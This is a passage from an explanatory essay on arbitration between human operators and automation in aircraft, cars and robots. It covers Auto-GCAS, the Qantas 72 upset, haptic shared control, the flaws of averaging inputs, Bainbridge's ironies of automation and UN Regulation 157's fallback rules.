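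A rough calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how late that is. Suppose the fighter in the 30-degree dive needs one second to roll upright. During that second it drops 100 metres. It then pulls out along an arc, and the radius of the arc sets how much more height it loses:

radius ≈ speed² ÷ (g × (5 − 1)) = 200² ÷ (9.8 × 4) ≈ 1,020 metres

height lost ≈ 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres

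The automatic escape has to begin about 240 metres above the ground, plus the margin. A warning for a pilot who needs three seconds to react would have to sound 300 metres higher. Pilots who fly low on purpose would hear it often and learn to ignore it. Because the automation reacts faster, it can wait until almost any pilot would want the pull-up and still save one who reacts slowly.

The system's design rules, in order of priority, are to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, to avoid impeding the pilot's mission, and to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, explains that the system should activate only when a ground collision would otherwise follow. Putting prevention last means accepting some crashes that a more readily triggered system would prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that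 the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions.

A pilot who disagrees with the automation can still prevail, but the automation acts when the pilot does nothing. In the design that Inagaki describes, the computer first gives a "pull-up" warning. It does not intervene if the pilot begins an aggressive escape, and it takes control only if the pilot does not respond. According to Defence Blog, Auto-GCAS also has an override, which on the F-16 is a paddle switch on the stick.

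The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither organisation dates its figure, so one count may just be newer. Some of these pilots might have pulled up at the last moment on their own, and the totals do not include any needless activations. But at least one pilot would almost certainly have died if the system had waited for his input. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilot, who was from an allied country, lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and recovered it.

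### Rejected take-offs

The case for automation is easy to make when the pilot has fainted, but harder when the pilot is awake, trained and possibly right. Inagaki analysed one such case, the rejected take-off, mathematically in papers published between 1997 and 2000. An airliner accelerating along the runway passes a speed called V1, which depends on its weight, the runway and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the crew should stop. Once the aircraft has reached V1, they should take off anyway and make an emergency landing, because an aircraft that starts braking too late can run off the end of the runway.

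Inagaki modelled a sensor that alerts the pilot to an engine failure but sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot may also misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, and may hesitate when unable to tell whether the alert is true. The loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. Inagaki then compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot is in charge with the expected loss when the computer is. Expected loss is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by its probability.

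A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why the answer depends on speed. In it, one alert in ten is false. The computer stops the aircraft at every alert, so its only error is a needless stop. The pilot spots every false alert but hesitates over a tenth of the real failures and stops late.

| Speed | Cost of a needless stop | Cost of a late stop | Computer's expected loss | Pilot's expected loss |
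|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09 |
| Just below V1 | 5 | 50 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5 |

At low speed there is plenty of runway left, so hesitation does little harm and the pilot's judgement is worth having. Just below V1, hesitation is the most harmful error, and with these numbers the computer does better than the pilot as long as fewer than half of all alerts are false.

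Inagaki's full model gives the same pattern. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. In between, the best choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot. Although this is a proof about a model, it weakens the case for giving one party the final say at every speed. Locating the boundary for a real airliner would require measured rates of false alerts and pilot hesitation.

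A less drastic remedy is to keep the pilot in charge and improve the display. An "Engine failure" alert means the pilot should abort the takeoff below V1 but continue it above V1, so the pilot has to interpret the alert under pressure. Inagaki proposed also showing "Go" or "Abort". In experiments with two colleagues, he found that the improved display alone led to less accurate decisions than switching authority between pilot and computer.

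### Warnings against automatic action

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, applied similar reasoning to cars. In their first case the car ahead brakes sharply and the driver does nothing. The computer can warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. If it detects danger and driver inaction independently, the chances of avoiding the accident are:

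with a warning: P(detects the danger) × P(detects the inaction) × P(driver responds)

with automatic braking: P(detects the danger) × P(detects the inaction)

The last factor in the first line cannot exceed 1, so automatic braking avoids at least as many accidents as a warning. With hypothetical detection rates of 95% and 99%, automatic braking avoids 94% of these accidents. If 80% of drivers respond to the warning in time, the warning avoids 75%.

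But the formulas cover only real emergencies. In safe traffic, both designs make the same number of false detections, but a false warning is mostly an annoyance, while sudden braking can cause a collision from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this risk without weighing it against the accidents avoided. Since most driving is safe, even a low rate of false detections could lead to enough harm to outweigh the benefit.

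In their second case, which closely matches the Airbus and Boeing designs, a driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Under "hard protection" the computer ignores the steering input for a while, and under "soft protection" it stiffens the wheel but lets a determined driver turn it. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but when the computer is wrong, it blocks a safe lane change that soft protection would allow.

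Inagaki and two colleagues tested these designs in a driving simulator in which the computer never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented accidents that warnings did not. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people welcome a machine that does what they failed to do, but resist being stopped from doing what they want. This fits Auto-GCAS, which mostly acts when pilots are doing nothing to avoid hitting the ground. It is less encouraging for hard limits in cars, because an irritated driver may switch the system off.

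Automation can also act unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time, which is a middle course between waiting for approval and acting first, then informing the operator. Inagaki reports a computer simulation that compared these three approaches in an emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power station. The version with a veto had the shortest expected completion time, while acting first put the least mental load on the operator.

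### Qantas flight 72

The most serious objection to all these designs is that they can act on false data. If the state estimate x is wrong, a filter can classify a safe state as dangerous and replace a good input with a harmful one. MCAS on the 737 MAX caused harm by acting on false sensor readings, even though the pilots were able to counter it. A hard limit may leave the pilot no way to counter such an error.

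On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 with 315 people aboard was cruising at 37,000 ft from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data units, which process measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack, began sending brief false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain flew by hand. Two minutes after the fault began, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but his sidestick had no effect on the pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, more gently, and the captain had no control of the pitch for about 2.8 seconds.

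For most measurements, the flight computers used the middle of the three values so that one faulty unit could not corrupt the result. The designers treated angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the nose. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, making the middle value wrong even if sensor 1 was correct. The computers therefore averaged sensors 1 and 2 and used the middle value as a check. If either sensor strayed too far from the middle value, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If it strayed for more than one second, they rejected that sensor's air data unit for the rest of the flight.

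The gap came at the end of the hold, when the computers accepted one new average without checking it. A spike shorter than one second started the hold, and a second spike happened to be present exactly when it ended. The true angle was 2.3 degrees and the false one 50.6:

(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 26 degrees

At the false value of 26 degrees, the wing would have been deeply stalled. The stall protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a separate function that counters pitch-up at high speed added another 6. The captain responded correctly and quickly, but under the arbitration rule his input had no effect until the false value had faded. A soft limit would probably have shortened the dive, since he was already pulling back.

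Soft limits do not prevent errors caused by bad data, however. The ATSB also describes a Boeing 777 that pitched up without any command near Perth in August 2005, after its software accepted readings from a failed accelerometer.

### How designers can limit the damage

Defenders of hard limits can point out that the sensor comparison nearly always worked. The Qantas accident is the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 in which this gap led to a pitch-down, and Airbus has since redesigned the calculation. A rare failure still has to be weighed against the stalls that the protection prevents, which are much harder to count because nobody investigates prevented accidents.

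The designers had also restricted the protections where a mistake would be deadliest. Below 500 ft, the stall protection acts only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would reject a faulty unit after one second. The other function works only at high speed with the wheels and flaps up. Airbus simulated a false stall command just above 500 ft, and the aircraft lost less than 100 ft even when the crew did nothing. Partly for this reason, the ATSB judged it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse than the injuries on flight 72.

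Another safeguard is to reduce the automation's control authority when its data are in doubt, which is the purpose of the three control laws. On flight 72 this came too late to help. The computers switched to alternate law about three seconds after the second pitch-down began, because their own internal checks had failed, and they had still not identified the faulty unit. Alternate law also keeps the function that had supplied 6 of the 10 degrees.

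The crew was faster, noticing within two minutes that the captain's instruments were unreliable, but no procedure told them to switch off the air data from the faulty unit. Airbus then issued one. When the same fault struck another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008, the crew shut off that unit's air data 28 seconds after the trouble began, and the flight controls were never affected. Shutting off faulty data gives people a useful form of priority even under hard limits, when they may not be able to override the protection itself.

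### The A320 event of October 2025

In an upset that looks similar at first, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025 pitched down at 35,000 ft in smooth air. It lost only about 100 ft, but 22 people had minor injuries. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US investigation records, cites a preliminary finding by Airbus that the software design of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) may have contributed. European and US regulators issued emergency orders on 28 November.

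In its notice *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the French accident investigation agency BEA says that the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened as control switched from one flight-control computer (ELAC) to another. Airbus said at the time that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computers' data. Lawyers for the passengers dispute that explanation and point to the switchover, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

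None of these accounts mentions a false angle-of-attack reading, an activated envelope protection, or pilot input that the computers rejected. The event therefore differs from Qantas 72 and provides little evidence about whether hard limits are a good idea. It involved a fault at a later stage, in the computers that carry out commands. Such a fault could move the elevator under any arbitration rule that leaves those computers between the pilot and the control surfaces.

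## The view that the two inputs should be combined

An arbitration rule can also let the person and the automation act on the machine at the same time, each with part of the control authority. Researchers call this shared control. They contrast it with traded control, in which the two take turns, as when a pilot takes over from the autopilot by pressing the disconnect button.

The argument for combining the two inputs starts from the danger of transferring control all at once. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, imagines a driver who is reading while the car drives itself. The driver looks up, wrongly thinks a crash is coming and jerks the wheel. If grabbing the wheel transfers full control, the car swerves, perhaps on a highway or in a street full of pedestrians.

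A complete switch also discards information. After the driver takes over, the computer may still have an accurate measurement of the lane, but nothing uses it. While the computer is in control, the driver's corrections have no effect unless they exceed a threshold. Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, add that people who regularly hand over control may lose their manual skills, and then have to take over when conditions are hardest. With shared control the driver never stops steering, so the driver or the computer can correct an error as it develops. Shared control also avoids mode changes that people can miss, a problem that contributed to the accident at Nagoya.

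### Feeling the automation through the wheel

The best-developed way to combine the two inputs is haptic shared control. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, define it as a design in which human and automation both exert forces on one control, such as a steering wheel, whose position remains the direct input to the vehicle. A motor pulls the wheel towards the angle the automation has calculated. The driver feels the pull and can relax and follow it, or push harder and hold the wheel somewhere else. If the motor is weaker than the driver, the driver can always override it.

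Abbink and colleagues contrast this with input mixing, in which a computer adds its own command between the control and the machine. The driver then can't tell what the computer is contributing or when to oppose it. The A300 at Nagoya had roughly this arrangement, since the pilot's column and the autopilot moved different surfaces on the tail.

A simple model shows what happens when driver and motor disagree. Suppose the driver's arms behave like a spring centred on the angle the driver wants, with stiffness kd, and the motor like a spring centred on the automation's angle, with stiffness km. The wheel stops where the two torques balance:

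wheel angle = (kd × driver's angle + km × automation's angle) ÷ (kd + km)

This is a weighted average, and the driver changes the weights by tensing or relaxing the arms.

Griffiths and Gillespie tested such a wheel on eleven people in a simple driving simulator. They had to follow the centreline of a winding road at 15 mph and steer around 30 obstacles on it. The motor pulled towards a point on the centreline 10 metres ahead, and the automation had no information about the obstacles, so the drivers had to push against the motor to avoid each one. Its torque never exceeded 0.82 newton-metres, which on a wheel 38 cm across is about 4 newtons at the rim, less than the weight of half a kilogram. Everyone drove with and without the motor in three conditions.

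| Condition | Steering error between obstacles, with the motor | Obstacles hit without the motor | Obstacles hit with the motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 30% lower | 0.57% | 2.8% |
| Screen blank except for one-second glimpses on request | 41% lower | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Driving while identifying which of three speakers played a tone | 38% lower | 3.4% | 4.3% |

With the motor on, drivers also asked for 29% fewer glimpses of the road and responded to the tones 18 milliseconds faster. The gentle pull therefore improved their steering and freed some attention, but it also made them hit more obstacles. The counts are small, and the difference in the tone condition could be due to chance. In the first condition, the percentages correspond to about two hits in 330 without the motor and nine with it. The drivers knew that avoiding obstacles was entirely their job and could have overpowered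 the motor, but even a weak force can bias a person's steering when the automation is wrong.

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared sharing control with switching it in a more demanding test, where both the driver and the automation could make mistakes. Eleven drivers faced ten obstacles per run. Two of the obstacles did not appear on the driver's screen, and two others were missing from the automation's data. Drivers had about four seconds to avoid an obstacle once it came into view. In one switching design the driver took over by pressing a button, and in the other the automation took over when it predicted a collision. The button gave the worst results when the automation missed an obstacle, and the automatic takeover gave the worst results when the driver could not see one. Haptic sharing performed best overall.

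Compared with a human or an automatic driver alone, the combined designs reduced collisions with obstacles that one of them had missed, but led to occasional collisions with obstacles that both could detect. The human drivers had been warned about the missing obstacles, which probably kept them more alert than someone who has driven for months without a failure.

The motor's controller in this study used integral action, so its force could build up while the driver held the wheel away from the automation's target. The controller reset its accumulated error whenever the wheel had matched the target for five samples in a row, but this doesn't help during a long disagreement, when the wheel never matches the target. The automation also replanned its path every 0.3 seconds from the driver's actual steering angle, which should keep most disagreements short.

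De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) write in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that few other studies have compared sharing and trading side by side. After debating the question in front of students for ten years, they concluded that sharing does better in environments of medium complexity and trading in simple ones. They also recall an earlier criticism that haptic guidance is only slightly better than manual driving. Abbink replied that its purpose is to keep people involved enough to catch the automation's errors. That is plausible, but Abbink and colleagues conceded in 2011 that hardly any experiments had examined overreliance or the loss of skill over long use.

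### Setting the weight

Many systems mix the two inputs in software, with or without forces on the control:

applied input = (1 − a) × human's input + a × automation's input

At *a* = 0 the human has full control, and at *a* = 1 the automation does. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015) uses this formula for a robot arm, and *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent one for cars. Switching is the special case in which *a* jumps between 0 and 1.

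The roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa developed the best-known version, called policy blending. (A policy is a rule that turns a situation into a command.) A person steers a robot arm towards one of several objects. The robot estimates which object the person wants, works out its own command for reaching it, and blends the two. To estimate the goal, it calculates how much of a detour the movement so far would be for each object. The probability of an object falls exponentially with the detour. If the detour is 1 unit for a cup and 3 for a bottle, and both were equally likely at the start:

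probability of the cup = e⁻¹ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88

The weight a then rises with the robot's confidence. A simple rule uses the distance d to the predicted object and a cut-off distance D:

a = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Beyond D the person steers alone, and at half that distance the two inputs have equal weight. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes the usual difficulties. The help can easily be too timid or too aggressive, and a wrong estimate leaves the user fighting the robot. Some users prefer to keep control even if the task takes longer.

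Owan and colleagues set the automation's weight, a, to 1 minus its probability of failure. Their robot had to put a peg into a hole whose position was known only approximately. The value of a falls from about 0.98 at two standard deviations from the expected position to 0.84 at one and 0.5 at the expected position itself, so the person, who watches through a camera, gains authority where the robot is most likely to miss. Together, the person and the robot tolerated position errors more than five times as large as the robot could alone. But when their commands were far apart, control switched rapidly between them near the hole until the researchers smoothed the changes in a.

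As the arm approaches the object, Dragan and Srinivasa's rule gives the robot more weight, while Owan's gives it less. Li, Bowman and Zhang (2020), in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control*, trace this conflict to two kinds of uncertainty, about which object the person wants and about whether the robot can reach it accurately. Their rule accounts for both, and it outperformed existing rules in simulations and experiments.

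Some designers instead use the size of the difference between the two commands to decide how to combine them. This difference is easy to measure, but even when it is large, it doesn't show which command is wrong, or whether either is.

A system can also learn how much weight to give each input. Oh and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error to earn a reward. The reward favoured the person's command when the robot had several distinct options, such as two ways around an obstacle, and the robot's command otherwise. The learned rule beat direct control, although the users were simulated. Robots that share control usually need a list of possible goals in advance, but the one Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey describe in *Learning to Share Autonomy from Repeated Human-Robot Interaction* learns tasks from repeated use.

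Mc Mahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, object to AI copilots that are always active, because constant assistance restricts the person and may worsen performance. Their copilot intervenes selectively. The newest systems blend the operator's input with the output of large pretrained models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. An operator's occasional corrections can guide such a model through an unfamiliar situation without retraining, and the model then finishes the task alone.

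### When the average hits the obstacle

None of these rules removes a basic flaw in averaging. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and a vehicle must steer at least 15 degrees to either side to clear it. The human steers 20 degrees left and the automation 20 degrees right. Both choices are safe. Counting right as positive, the blend is:

applied input = (1 − a) × (−20) + a × 20 = 40a − 20

For every a between 0.125 and 0.875, the result lies between −15 and 15 degrees and the vehicle hits the obstacle. With equal weights, it drives straight into the middle. Below 0.125 the human is steering almost alone, and above 0.875 the automation has overridden the human's good decision. A gradual handover makes things worse here, because a has to pass through every value that causes a collision.

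The same arithmetic applies to haptic wheels. In the spring model, a equals km ÷ (kd + km), so the driver can get past on the left only if their arms are at least seven times as stiff as the motor. That is easy against a motor as weak as Griffiths and Gillespie's, but much harder against a strong one. Such disagreements may also explain some of the collisions that Bhardwaj and colleagues saw with obstacles that both the driver and the automation could detect.

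Trautman argues in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) that averaging works when each side has a single best option with less suitable ones spread around it. For example, the readings of two thermometers in the same room can be averaged because the true temperature is probably near both. Averaging generally fails when either side has several good options with bad ones in between, such as two routes around an obstacle. In *Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock* (2017), he describes the practical result as a deadlock in which the robot can only freeze or collide.

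His alternative keeps all the automation's possible routes in play. It scores each route for safety and efficiency, multiplies that by a score for agreement with the human, and follows the route with the highest product. In his model, agreement falls with the squared difference between the two directions. These invented numbers apply it to the obstacle, taking the human's wish to go left as certain:

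| Route | Automation's score | Agreement with the human | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees left | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 20 degrees right | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The automation would have gone to the right on its own, but the human's input changes the choice to left. The full method also allows for uncertainty about what the human wants.

A simpler remedy is to keep the blend and add a safety filter that blocks unsafe results. Trautman objects that a filter can leave a car stuck. When merging into heavy traffic, a driver may spot a gap or make eye contact with another driver, while the automation finds no route that it rates as safe enough, so the filter overrules the driver. His own method retains unlikely routes, so the driver's input can still select one.

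The proposed replacement for averaging cannot select a route that the automation has ruled out completely. This helps when a startled driver swerves towards oncoming traffic, but it is dangerous when the automation has ruled out the only safe route because of a false sensor reading. The 2015 paper reports no experiments, and the cases in the 2016 paper are thought experiments, so the mathematical criticism of averaging is better supported than the proposed replacement.

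Engineers at Delft University of Technology have tested a solution that stays within haptic control. Abbink and colleagues describe a steering wheel that becomes softer around the angle leading into the obstacle. In an emergency, it can push away from that angle, so the driver has to use force to hold the wheel straight. The driver picks a side, and the motor then helps complete the manoeuvre. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often, used less force and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner with this help than without it. Unlike the wheel in Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment, this one needs sensors that detect the obstacle.

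Some commands cannot be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a human who commands "up" while the automation commands "right". It proposes blending probabilities instead, so that the system picks one of the two commands at random with the blended odds. This avoids a meaningless compromise, but picking again at each step could make a robot alternate between two plans.

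### Two pilots, two sidesticks

In Airbus airliners such as the A330, each pilot has a sidestick, and if both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two movements, up to the limit of one full deflection. No mechanical link connects the sticks, so neither pilot feels what the other is doing. Both inputs come from people, but the arithmetic is similar when one comes from an automatic controller. If the captain moves the stick halfway left and the first officer halfway right, the aircraft receives no roll command. Adding can also go wrong when the pilots agree. If each pulls halfway back to avoid the same danger, the aircraft receives a full pull that neither intended.

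Airbus provides a priority button on each stick. While a pilot holds it down, the other stick has no effect. If both pilots press their buttons, the last to press has priority. If a pilot holds the button for about 40 seconds, the other stick stays off after the pilot releases it, until either pilot presses a button again. A red light alerts the pilot who has lost priority. When both sticks move and neither pilot has pressed a button, lights flash in front of both pilots and a recorded voice says "dual input".

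The priority button lets one pilot cancel the other's input, which matches the normal procedure that only one pilot flies at a time. It works only if a pilot realises that there is a conflict. In an emergency, the spoken warning may come late because other voice alerts take precedence over it. Both pilots of Air France 447 were moving their sticks near the end of that flight in 2009. Some newer aircraft, such as the Gulfstream G500 business jet, have sidesticks that move together, so each pilot can feel the other's input, just as haptic shared control lets drivers feel the automation's input.

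### Responsibility for a blended command

Blending also makes it harder to assign responsibility. In the obstacle example with equal weights, the vehicle drives straight ahead although neither side chose that. The driver and the manufacturer can each point out that their side steered away from the obstacle. With traded control, investigators can at least establish which side had control at the time.

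Defenders of haptic sharing, including Griffiths and Gillespie, reply that drivers remain responsible because they can feel the automation's force and overcome it. The Delft wheel leaves the driver to choose between hitting a pedestrian and steering into a ditch. Abbink and colleagues argue that car companies may not want to be responsible for that choice, and that drivers are unlikely to want a machine to make it.

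This reply is reasonable for a weak motor whose pull the driver can feel. It is much less convincing when software changes the weight without the driver noticing, or mixes in a command that never reaches the driver's hands. Even the weak motor made drivers hit more obstacles, so being able to overpower the automation does not make its contribution harmless. A recording of both inputs and the weight given to each would let investigators work out what each side had contributed to a crash, but they would still need a rule for dividing the blame.

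## The view that safety should not depend on a last-second takeover

Shared control is meant to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's errors. On the fourth view, people will often be uninvolved, so the system needs a fallback, which is a safe state it can reach or a safe manoeuvre it can perform by itself. People may still step in, and may do better than the fallback, but the system has to be safe enough when they don't.

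### What automation leaves to people

The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied process plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, including most emergencies. Operators also have to monitor the automation. The irony is that automation takes away the easier work that kept operators in practice for the harder tasks they still have to do.

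Manual skill fades without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while someone out of practice overshoots, corrects and can set the whole plant oscillating. That person also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own correction. A takeover usually means that something has broken, so it requires more skill than normal running.

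Operators also lose track of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people running a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no time to do this and must make decisions with very little information.

Having the operator watch the automation does not solve the problem of last-second takeovers. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Feedback control can also hide a growing fault until it is too late, as when an autopilot keeps the wings level while ice builds up unevenly on them.

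Training is of limited help because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get so little practice.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown when stopping the process is simple and inexpensive. She accepts manual shutdown if the process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

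The fallback view extends Bainbridge's advice on fast failures to nearly all failures. She expected people to stay heavily involved and discussed how computers could support them. But her argument is hard to rebut if the alternative is handing a malfunctioning machine to a bored operator. The FAA applied similar reasoning to the 737 MAX redesign.

Some invented numbers show how much a fallback could add. Suppose drivers respond properly to 90% of requests to take over, and the fallback works 99% of the time:

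without a fallback: 0.1 = 1 request in 10 goes wrong

with a fallback: 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 request in 1,000 goes wrong

The fallback works as a second line of defense only if it is no more likely to fail when the driver fails than at other times, and if the fault that triggered the takeover request has not also damaged it.

### How UN Regulation No. 157 works

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies this view to cars that keep their lane and their distance without further input from the driver. It covers speeds up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver need not watch the road but must be available to take over. The car must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds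 it asks the driver to take over.

The regulation calls that request a transition demand. The car also issues one if it detects a failure, if the driver unbuckles the seat belt, or if it meets something it can't handle, such as roadworks. Films and other distractions on the car's displays stop at once. The car keeps driving while it waits. Within four seconds it must step up the warning and add one the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in the least risky place it can reach, which may be its own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver can't reactivate it until the engine is next started.

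At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, a car that holds its speed for the full ten seconds covers:

36.1 × 10 + 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 metres

At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres. The figures matter most for events the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit. The takeover demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. Its timing therefore depends on the fallback stop and not on how quickly drivers take over, which varies widely.

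The ten-second period does not apply to sudden hazards. If only braking at 5 metres per second squared or more can prevent a collision, the car must brake or swerve by itself. It may also start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

A driver who wants to take over can switch the system off or simply use the controls:

| Driver's input | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steering | Overrides the car's steering once the force and its duration pass a threshold, which varies with how attentive the driver is |
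| Braking | Overrides the car's speed control if it slows the car harder than the system is doing, or holds it at a standstill |
| Accelerating | May override the speed control, but must not make the system breach the regulation's other requirements |
| Using the turn indicator | Starts a transition demand |

The regulation gives no figure for the steering force, so manufacturers choose the thresholds and have to justify them to the testing body. Braking or accelerating switches the whole system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. This is sensible because a driver who wakes and stamps on the brake would otherwise leave nobody steering.

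The human does not always prevail. The car may weaken or ignore an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision, and during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay switching off until the danger has passed. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can always override the system. In May 2026 the UK proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction (*UN R157*, 2026), although the car can also delay deactivation.

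### Where the UN rules stand in late 2026

Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved a broader set of rules, the first global ones for systems that do all of the driving, including in vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) names China, the European Union, Japan and the United States among the supporters.

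The rules come in two versions. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common text that countries write into their own law. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months from 30 July to object. Only objections from more than a fifth of the parties would block it. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which is too early for Regulation 185. Even once it is in force, the regulation will not put driverless cars on the road by itself, because each country still decides what to permit, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out.

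The new rules distinguish systems that rely on a "fallback user", who must take over on request, from systems that never need one. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a car that relies on a fallback user must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if that person is unavailable or doesn't respond. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this condition as a full stop with the parking brake on. The rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than Regulation 157 does. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, Japan's delegate explains that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and reports from cars in use.

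Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, submitted a series of amendments in September and October 2026 that call for a firmer fallback, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. If too little time remained for a safe handover, the car would have to go to its fallback instead of attempting the handover. During a handover, the car would give up control gradually as the driver took over, and could take control back if the vehicle's response became unsafe. This would add a short period of shared control to a rule based on switching control between the car and the driver. A new working group will hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

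### Aircraft with a fallback and aircraft without one

Bainbridge gave an aircraft in the air as an example of a process that nobody can simply shut down. Some small aircraft now have a fallback called Autoland, which flies to a runway and lands when the pilot cannot. Garmin, a maker of cockpit electronics, won US approval for it in 2020. A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. It can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding or, on some aircraft, after a loss of cabin pressure. The system chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, announces its plans by radio in a synthetic voice, lands and brakes to a stop. A pilot who recovers can cancel it with one press of the autopilot disconnect button.

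Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It transmitted a message to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, then landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to the operator, both pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system on because they were unsure how the emergency would develop.

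The flight is good evidence that Autoland works outside tests, but it does not show that the system saved two lives, because the pilots could probably have landed themselves. It also illustrates the relationship between human and fallback that this view recommends. The aircraft did not need a decision from the crew, and they could have taken control at any point in the descent if they disliked what it was doing.

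Airliners can land automatically too, but their crews have to choose the airport, set up the approach and extend the flaps and wheels. This matters for proposals to leave one pilot at the controls in cruise while the other sleeps, which would let airlines operate long flights without extra crew. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as those with two pilots on duty. Its concerns included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking between pilots, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up.

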